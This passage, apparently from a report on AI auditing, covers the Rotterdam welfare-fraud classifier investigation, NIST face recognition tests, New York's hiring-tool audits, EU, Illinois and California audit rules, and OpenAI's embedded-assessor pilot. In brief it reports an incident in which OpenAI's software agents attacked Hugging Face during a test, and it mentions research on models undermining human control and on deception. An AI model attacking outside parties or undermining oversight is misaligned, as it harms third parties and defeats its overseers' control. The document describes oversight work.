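Journalists don't have regulators' inspection powers. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share the code behind its welfare-fraud classifier. Rotterdam's first response included the code used to train the model, a list of variables ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for the city's data scientists. The city released the trained model only later, when it faced possible court action. It refused to provide the training data, which the reporters got only through the accident described in the first section.

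With the model file, Lighthouse Reports could score as many real or altered records as it wanted. The reporters treated the highest-scoring 10% as high risk, as the city did, and made two comparisons for each variable. The first compared the real records of different groups, such as men and women, and the second was the kind of swap described in the first section.

Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real records and almost 0.02 higher in the swapped copies. Being recorded as a woman therefore raised the score, but other differences between men and women partly hid the effect. In the swap, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk. When the reporters changed all the variables for language skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch.

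The source code helped the reporters avoid testing the model on people who could not exist. For example, anyone recorded as a parent must have at least one child. The reporters found more than 130 such rules in the code and the data. An auditor who had only a list of variables could easily break some of these rules and so measure how the model responds to impossible records.

The reporters also examined combinations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, follows a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranks 16,815th among 30,000 recipients, where a higher number means a higher risk and those above 27,000 may face investigation. The reporters changed his record step by step:

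| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

No single change puts the man above 27,000, but together they do. The positions are estimates, because the reporters simulated the 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city gave them. The effect of each change may also depend on the order in which the changes are made, since the model's decision trees can apply different tests to men and women.

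### What queries would have missed in Rotterdam

An auditor with only black-box access and a set of realistic records could have found the effects of sex and language. The reporters measured these effects by feeding records into the model and comparing the scores, which they could also have done through an online service. Having the model file let them do this without limits and without the city watching, but they did not have to interpret the model's 500 trees.

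Other findings came from the training data, the code and the documents. Age was the most important variable in the model, and young people received higher scores. Queries would have revealed that, but not how little data supported the higher scores. Of the 12,707 people in the training data, only 52 were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. An auditor who saw only the high scores might have assumed that the city had found a lot of fraud among young people.

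Internal documents revealed another problem with the training data. About half of the people in it were labelled as having broken the rules, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The city had chosen some of the others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as men in a certain postcode. If tips uncover more violations than random checks do, and more of the tips concern women, the model could learn to associate women with fraud even if men and women break the rules equally often. Lighthouse Reports did not know how the city had selected each person, so it could not establish which groups this had affected. The labels also combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes.

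The code contained a script to check whether the model flagged people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status too often. The handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had never used the script, although it had run similar tests and found some groups overrepresented. Inspectors cannot find out whether a developer carried out a check just by querying the model.

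The reporters also learned how the city had prepared the inputs. Caseworkers could write a general comment about a recipient, and the system recorded 1 if there was a comment and 0 if not. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". An auditor who could enter comments might have discovered this, but only if they thought to compare two opposite ones. An auditor who could send only the finished 1s and 0s could not have found out.

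The case also provides a small test of whether artificial records can address privacy concerns. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial records with statistical patterns similar to the real ones, to check that using the model's own training data had not biased the results. These records are anonymous, so others can use them to repeat the analysis. Most results were similar. But when the reporters simply compared men and women, men were slightly more likely to be high risk in the artificial data, whereas women were in the real data. The swap showed a penalty for women in both. An operator that gives auditors only artificial records may therefore mislead them about gaps between groups, even if the records are good enough to test individual criteria.

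The reporters still lacked the fraud labels they needed to compare error rates for men and women. Labels are part of a training set, so an authority using Article 74 could demand them from the provider of a high-risk system.

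## Who carries out independent audits, and under what rules

The Rotterdam reporters appointed themselves, chose their own tests and published the results. A formal independent audit needs rules that set who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor examines, who sees the findings, and what happens if the audit finds problems. The table compares six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses or pays the examiner | What the examiner checks | Who sees the result | What follows failure |
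|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government tests of face recognition | Developers volunteer, the government pays | Errors on hidden photographs | Everyone | Nothing automatic |
| New York City audits of hiring tools | The employer or the tool's vendor | Selection rates by sex and race | Everyone, in summary | No penalty for a poor result |
| EU self-assessment | No outside examiner | Documents and procedures | Authorities, on request | The provider has to correct the system |
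| EU assessment by a notified body | The provider | Documents and procedures, with tests if needed | The provider and authorities | No certificate, so no sale |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the state's law and the developer's own safety rules | Everyone, with redactions | Possible civil penalties |
| OpenAI's pilot with embedded assessors | OpenAI chose them | Selected questions about models and safeguards | Everyone, with redactions | No stated consequence |

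### Face recognition tests at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, tests software that classifies pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people. Developers write their software to an interface that NIST publishes and submit a compiled copy, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST first checks that the copy gives the same outputs as it did on the developer's machine. It then runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

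NIST's tests are free and voluntary. NIST limits how often a developer may submit a new version, so developers can't learn much about the hidden photographs through repeated attempts. Because NIST runs the software itself, a developer can't change its output after seeing the photographs.

In NIST's study of demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. These false matches were generally most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter.

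Suppose software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people in one group. If the rate is 50 times as high in another group, it wrongly matches 1 in 200 there.

These figures describe software from 2019, and the gaps varied widely even then. NIST continues to publish results, so a buyer today should look up the specific algorithm. NIST sets no pass mark, and a police force may use a different version or cut-off from the one tested. The tests also don't show which features of a face the software relies on.

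### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The employer or the vendor hires the auditor, who must have had no part in developing, selling or using the tool and no direct financial interest in either company.

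The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women, the rates are 30% and 22%, so the ratio for women is 0.73. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex.

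An old rule of thumb from federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool finds good candidates, since a tool that picked people at random would have ratios close to 1.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to theirs, since it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Employers decide this themselves, and outsiders cannot check their decisions.

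The city's enforcement did little to settle the question. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly here, because candidates who never receive a notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

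### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the type of high-risk classifier determines who carries out the conformity assessment before release:

- For employment, education, credit and welfare benefits, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality-management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that development followed the documentation.
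- For biometric systems such as face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied recognised European standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body.
- For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the law on that product. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a classifier in such a product counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessor.

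A welfare agency that builds its own classifier, as CAF does, could therefore develop, use and assess the same system. An outside body would be more likely to examine a hospital's diagnostic software.

The provider can choose any suitable notified body and pays for its work. The assessors review the quality system and the documentation, and can run their own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. As a last resort, they can obtain the trained model and its weights. If they refuse a certificate, the provider cannot put the system on the market. A provider that assesses itself does not face that risk, but an authority that later finds a violation can fine it up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

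### Annual audits in Illinois

In the United States, the newest audit laws apply to the companies that build the largest AI models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore does not cover the small classifiers that hospitals and welfare agencies use. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

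From 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to reduce that risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The developer must then hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has met the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework.

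The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the outcome, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, explain the methods and list the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also request the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. According to a summary on Mondaq, the penalties for violations, such as failing to have an audit, are up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for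 these penalties.

Companies write much of the standard they are audited against. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run 200 hacking tasks on every new model and to add safeguards if the model completes more than 60% of them. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the tasks and added safeguards when a model reached 70%. But if a model that completes 50% is already dangerous, the company may still be following its framework when it adds no safeguards. The law requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, so a competent auditor could point out a weak procedure, but the audit duty doesn't clearly require the auditor to test the model.

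### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026, California adopted two laws about auditors. Under one of them, SB 813, audits are voluntary, and no developer or operator has to undergo one as a condition of doing business in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency designates independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

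An organisation that wants this status must describe its methods and show that it has qualified staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The company it assesses may pay it at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations for reasons such as misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. They may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months, according to the summary of both laws on Mondaq. The register will let the public report misconduct by auditors, according to the legislative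 digest on CalMatters. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

Companies have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This could encourage careful companies to get audited, but it could also reward a company for choosing a narrow audit that was unlikely to find anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

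### What California's advisers recommended

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, earlier than SB 813 required. He also asked for recommendations on further legislation. The agency prepared its report with emergency officials and four outside experts, and published it in November.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that the advisers want the state, rather than companies, to set baseline safety standards and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under the Illinois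 law, by contrast, the developer can redact the copy that officials receive.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the advisers also propose that the state be able to withdraw the licence of an auditor that lacks independence or expertise, and that it consider assigning auditors to companies itself. They would let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, so a failed assessment could have serious consequences for its developer.

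The recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts, and they cover only catastrophic risks, not discrimination by hiring or welfare classifiers. Some of the report's co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to assess other harms later. That may be true of licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, but testing for those harms would require different data and skills.

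### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. The pledges followed a July incident in which OpenAI's software agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot. They will study whether models act as their developers intend (alignment) and the safeguards around the models.

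| Assessor | Main subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October |
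| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with findings also published |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. This is much more than most outside testers get, and it includes both white-box and outside-the-box access. With several checkpoints, assessors could see how a behaviour developed.

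It still falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to staff. Apollo's assessors, for example, must tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these arrangements.

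Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual team members. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The terms also differ between assessors, which makes their conclusions harder to compare.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has some useful protections. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how a removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo may publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report a refusal to confirm. These terms come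 from Apollo's announcement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Readers of such a report can therefore learn that something is missing, but not what. Apollo's four months would end around March 2027, so it is too early to judge the pilot by its findings.

OpenAI also links the pilot to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six American technology companies signed in September. The six have since promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On that schedule, a company could hire its auditor a month before finishing the standards the auditor would check.

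### Auditing procedures and examining models

In many of these arrangements, "audit" can mean either checking whether a company followed certain procedures or examining what a model does or has learned. The pneumonia classifier from the earlier sections shows the difference.

Suppose the hospital's written procedure requires a test on new X-rays from three outside hospitals and approval by a senior doctor. An auditor of procedures would look for the test results and the signature, while an examiner of the model would remove the printed tag from some X-rays and see whether the scores fell. If all three outside hospitals used the same tags, the hospital could follow its procedure while the classifier still relied on the tags.

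Examining a model doesn't replace checking procedures either. Finding no fault in today's version doesn't show whether the hospital will test the next version, record complaints or prevent staff from using the classifier on children if it was trained only on adults. An auditor of procedures can check all of these.

NIST and New York's auditors measure outputs, but they don't look for the criteria a classifier uses. Self-assessment in the EU and the audits in Illinois deal mostly with documents and controls. An EU notified body can do both, but the AI Act doesn't require it to identify the criteria of every classifier it certifies. In OpenAI's pilot, Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, and Apollo will investigate whether training rewarded attempts to undermine control. Transluce examines OpenAI's tests to learn how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation,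 according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

An audit report should therefore state which kind of work the auditor did. A clean report on procedures may be good evidence that a company is well run, but weak evidence that a particular classifier has no shortcuts.

### When the company pays its auditor

Illinois and California both forbid audit fees that depend on the result. This prevents the most direct form of influence, but auditors still want to be rehired. Suppose a company pays its auditor 1 million dollars a year and rehires it 90% of the time after a favourable report but 60% of the time after a critical one. A critical report then reduces the auditor's expected income next year by 300,000 dollars.

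Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Future access may matter to these evaluators as much as money.

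In the same story, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

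Pooled money would not be enough if each company could still choose its auditor. In the example above, the auditor would lose the same $300,000 after a critical report, whoever paid the fee. The proposal to have California officials assign auditors addresses this more directly, because a company could no longer replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. The state would also have to guarantee access, or companies could punish auditors by showing them less the next time.

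When a public agency runs the classifier, an auditor chosen by the same government may face similar pressure. The audit of New York's hiring law avoided some of that pressure because a state official examined the work of a city department. A welfare agency's auditor could likewise answer to a court of auditors or to parliament rather than to the ministry in charge of benefits.

### Whether enough people can do the work

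The Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts on the safety of the largest models, but it doesn't create a licence or a register. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who run a company that sells AI assurance, argue that the profession the law relies on does not yet exist. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a list of controls but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist laboratories know the models but usually test them instead of certifying compliance.

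The Malackowskis add that many of these laboratories have research relationships with the companies, which they say the law forbids. The text of the law is less strict, prohibiting financial interests between the two sides but allowing the developer to pay for the auditor's services. It is unclear whether a paid research project counts as a financial interest. If it does, the law could exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates.

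Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as considerably worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Six days was little time for three people to investigate so many records, and more time would have helped.

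California's register and its designation of verification organisations should make it easier to recognise competent auditors and exclude bad ones, but they don't train new auditors. Some independence rules may reduce the supply of auditors at first, since many people who understand these models have recently worked for the companies that build them. The 12-month rule in AB 1405 is a reasonable compromise, because it bars such people only from auditing matters they were recently responsible for.

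Under AB 1405, licensed accountants in good standing also automatically meet some of the rules on independence and reporting. That makes sense for an audit of controls, but an accountant who examines a classifier's criteria still needs someone who can design a counterfactual test or find a shortcut in the data. For assessments of general-purpose models, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues recommend skills in areas including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and bias. A team may be able to cover these areas when a single auditor could not.

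The shortage should be less serious for small classifiers. An auditor with ordinary statistical training can calculate the impact ratios for a hiring tool, and a few journalists examined Rotterdam's model. The harder problem is getting someone with legal authority to order the audit and obtain the records.

### Whether auditors need a common standard

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI audits. Its representative told lawmakers that a register without such standards would lead to inconsistent work and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. An earlier version of SB 813 would have partly addressed this by creating a state commission to publish both minimum and more demanding standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the enacted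 law, the agency only sets requirements for the auditors, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

The November recommendations would bring back state standards for the systems. The argument for such standards is strong where auditors can agree on what to measure. NIST can rank face recognition software because it knows which photographs show the same person, and it runs every algorithm on the same images. Without a common test, developers could each publish good results from tests that suited their own software.

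A standard can also be too narrow, as New York's impact ratio is. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations that assess a system only to meet a legal requirement tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that companies without strong legal duties will treat testing as a performance to reassure the public.

Regulators could standardise the parts that make audits comparable and leave auditors free to choose additional tests. For a hiring classifier, the fixed part could include the impact ratio, error rates where the right answers are known, and a statement of the access the auditor had. The auditor would have a separate budget for investigating suspicious results. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed standards for auditors' independence. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and they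 want companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If two groups with the same access reached different conclusions about a classifier, a regulator would at least know what to investigate next.
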